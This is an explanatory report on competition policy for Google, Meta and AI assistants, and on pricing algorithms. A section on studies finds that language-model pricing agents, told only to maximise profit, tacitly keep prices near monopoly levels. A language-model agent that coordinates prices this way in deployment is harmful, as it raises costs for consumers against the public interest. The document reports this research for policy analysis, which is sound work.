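In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first decides whether a company has "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and then imposes requirements tailored to that company. The CMA designated Google in October 2025. According to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*, Google handles 90% of British searches.

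The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives publishers control over how Google uses their search content in generative AI, so a newspaper can keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective criteria, including in its AI features. The CMA has also imposed a rule on data portability. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* notes that companies harmed by a breach can enforce these requirements themselves, which they can't do with voluntary commitments.

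In January 2026 the CMA also proposed choice screens, lists from which users pick a search engine. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens alone had failed to change market conditions in Europe. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), an American experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, suggests why. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Many people apparently reject a rival they have never properly tried, and a choice screen doesn't give them that experience.

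In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. It had spent $26.3 billion on such deals in 2021. The government asked him to ban the payments and make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused both requests, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He later limited default contracts to one year.

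Mehta applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, so that Google couldn't use the same method to dominate AI. He showed restraint partly because he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than traditional search companies had been for decades.

Annual contracts may not help a weaker rival much. If Google earns $30 a year from each phone on which it is the default, and a rival with poorer results could earn $15, Google can win every year by bidding $16. A ban on payments would stop this, but Mehta worried about the phone and browser makers that depend on the money. Sharing data could improve the rival's results and let it bid more, though Allcott, Castillo and colleagues expect sharing Google's data with Microsoft to have only a modest effect on market shares. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

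The case for break-up is that a company can obey an order to share and still exclude its rivals in other ways. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues studied a 1956 settlement that made the Bell telephone company license its patents free of charge. Innovation rose in other industries but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out. But a forced sale can damage the product. Chrome, for example, relies on Google's engineers and security systems, and a buyer might maintain it less well.

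### AI assistants on WhatsApp and Android

Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses, which kept out rival AI assistants and left users with Meta's own. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let the rivals back in while an antitrust investigation continues. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying. Meta had offered access for a fee, but the Commission considered it too high for competitors to survive.

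Meta objects that OpenAI and other large companies will now get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. A fee based on Meta's costs would address that objection, but MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta must restore its earlier terms, including free service messages. If the Commission eventually clears Meta, the company will have carried its rivals' messages for free for up to three years. The Commission accepted that risk because a start-up that closes during the investigation won't reopen if Meta loses.

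In July the European Commission set out what Google must do under the Digital Markets Act. On Android phones, Gemini can respond to a spoken phrase, read the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, which most rival assistants can't do. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rival assistants free of charge, nearly all by August 2027. From January 2027 Google must also share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

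*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that such deep access for outside apps bypasses safety guardrails. The danger is serious, since an assistant that can act in other apps, for example to order dinner, might also empty a bank account. In response, the Commission requires users' consent and allows Google to require certification for five of the most sensitive features. Independent experts will take part in certification, and each decision must take no more than four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this gives back to Google some of the discretion that an earlier draft had removed. Some control seems necessary, but it would be safer to leave the final decision to someone who doesn't compete with the applicant.

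### How pricing programs avoid a price war

Opening a market helps consumers only if the companies in it compete on price. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which cost them $100 a pair, to 1,000 customers a day. At $120, each shop sells 500 pairs and makes $10,000 a day. If one cuts its price to $115, it wins every customer and makes $15,000 that day. But if the other shop matches the cut the next day, each makes $7,500 a day from then on. The first shop gained $5,000 from the cut but now makes $2,500 a day less than before, so it is worse off after the third day of matching. A program that learns this by trial and error will leave the price at $120, even if nobody told it to cooperate.

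In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each product cost 1.00 to make and would have sold for about 1.47 under competition and about 1.92 under a monopoly. Two programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competition. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. With four programs, the figure for extra profit was still 56%. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which would be impractical for any real shop.

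Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by 9% at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without. Where only two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and not at all if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, possibly because the programs needed time to learn. This is the best evidence from a real market, though some of the stations may have been misclassified.

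Language models can keep prices high without that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of models to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The researchers also replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and the model then charged more. They got similar results with GPT-5.2.

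*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real competitors may use different ones. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested different arrangements in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Models that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Models that saw only a summary of their own results, and revised their strategy every 25 rounds, drove prices down close to cost. In one run, a model faced a simple program that raised its price after each sale. The model began matching the program's price in round 3, and both reached the maximum price by round 21.

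This suggests that regulators should look at what information a pricing model receives as well as its instructions. They could ban sellers from feeding rivals' live prices into pricing software. But a shop that can't see a competitor's discount can't match it, so the rule could also keep prices high. A ban makes most sense in markets with few sellers, where the risk of coordination is greatest.

### Laws against shared pricing software

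US antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices, but it allows a company to watch its competitors and match their prices. A petrol station, for example, can match the price posted across the road. If two companies' pricing programs separately learn to avoid a price war, there may be no agreement for a court to find. A judge would also struggle to order the companies to stop, since "charge less" isn't a clear instruction.

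The case is easier to make when competitors share a supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it private data about their rents, which it used to advise their competitors. RealPage said its software helped landlords respond to supply and demand. The company settled in November 2025 without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing, and agreed that any private data it used to train its models would be at least 12 months old.

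In 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that rent-pricing software cost tenants $70 a month for each apartment priced with it, while a study by Calder-Wang and Kim put the figure at about $25. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords using the software cut rents faster when demand fell, a benefit tenants would lose under a total ban.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in every industry if two or more businesses use it and it relies on competitors' data. The law forbids using or distributing such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring anyone to adopt the price the software recommends. It also makes claimants' cases harder to dismiss at an early stage. But it would probably not cover two shops whose separate programs learn to keep prices high, because the shops have neither agreed on anything nor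 pressured anyone.

New York's law covers only housing but goes further. Since December 2025, it has been illegal for landlords there to knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that coordinates information from several landlords. The state doesn't have to prove a separate agreement between them. RealPage sued, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. The First Amendment doesn't protect a phone call in which two companies fix prices, though such a call looks like speech, just as a recommendation to one landlord does.

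### Prices set from personal data

Sellers can also use software to charge each customer a different price, based on what they know about that customer. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra tested this on business customers of a recruitment website. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers were worse off overall, although more than 60% of them paid less.

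A ban on setting individual prices based on surveillance would raise prices for some people, perhaps including the poorest. The case for a ban is stronger when customers have nowhere else to go, or when the data shows desperation more than ability to pay. For example, an airline that learns about a funeral from a passenger's messages could charge them more. A bill that Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced in 2025 would ban the practice, with exceptions such as discounts for students or veterans.

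Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers that use personal data to set a price to tell the customer that an algorithm did so, or risk a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The notice helps customers who can compare offers but does little for those with only one seller to choose from.

### How market power affects safety

A company has less reason to make its product safe when users can't easily switch to a rival. Suppose the chatbot company deciding whether to buy the $30 million filter would lose $40 million of business without it in a competitive market, so it would buy the filter. If most users would stay because a rival can't import their conversations, the company would lose only $10 million and wouldn't buy it. Data portability can therefore make a product safer, and liability matters more where users can't easily switch.

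But competition can make companies less careful when customers don't bear the harm. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied vehicle emissions tests in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, because drivers wanted to pass and the pollution harmed other people. AI developers could similarly loosen restrictions to attract customers who want fewer of them. More competition therefore doesn't remove the need for liability to bystanders.

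Liability can protect large companies from competition. Damages usually grow with the harm a company does, but some costs of preparing for lawsuits are about the same for companies of any size. If testing, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 20 cents per user for a company with 100 million users and $20 per user for one with a million. There is little direct evidence on AI companies, but European privacy law is a similar case. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% just after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Shared testing facilities could lower costs for start-ups. Exempting start-ups from liability would be riskier, because a small company can release a dangerous model.

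Rules that open up a platform can also make it unclear who pays for harm. If a rival's assistant deletes a family's photographs through access that Google had to provide, the assistant's developer is the obvious defendant. Google might also face a claim, but the EU's new product liability rules excuse a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with the law. That defence should fail if Google could have prevented the damage with a safeguard the Commission allowed.

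Antitrust law can also discourage rivals from agreeing on safety limits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition is harmful. AI developers that agreed to delay a dangerous model could face a similar objection. Subscribers have already sued four developers over an alleged slowdown.

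Courts have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors, because companies can also agree to be less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Congress could let AI developers share test results and agree on minimum precautions under an agency's supervision, while forbidding them to discuss prices. If the agency set the minimum precautions itself, developers wouldn't need an agreement.
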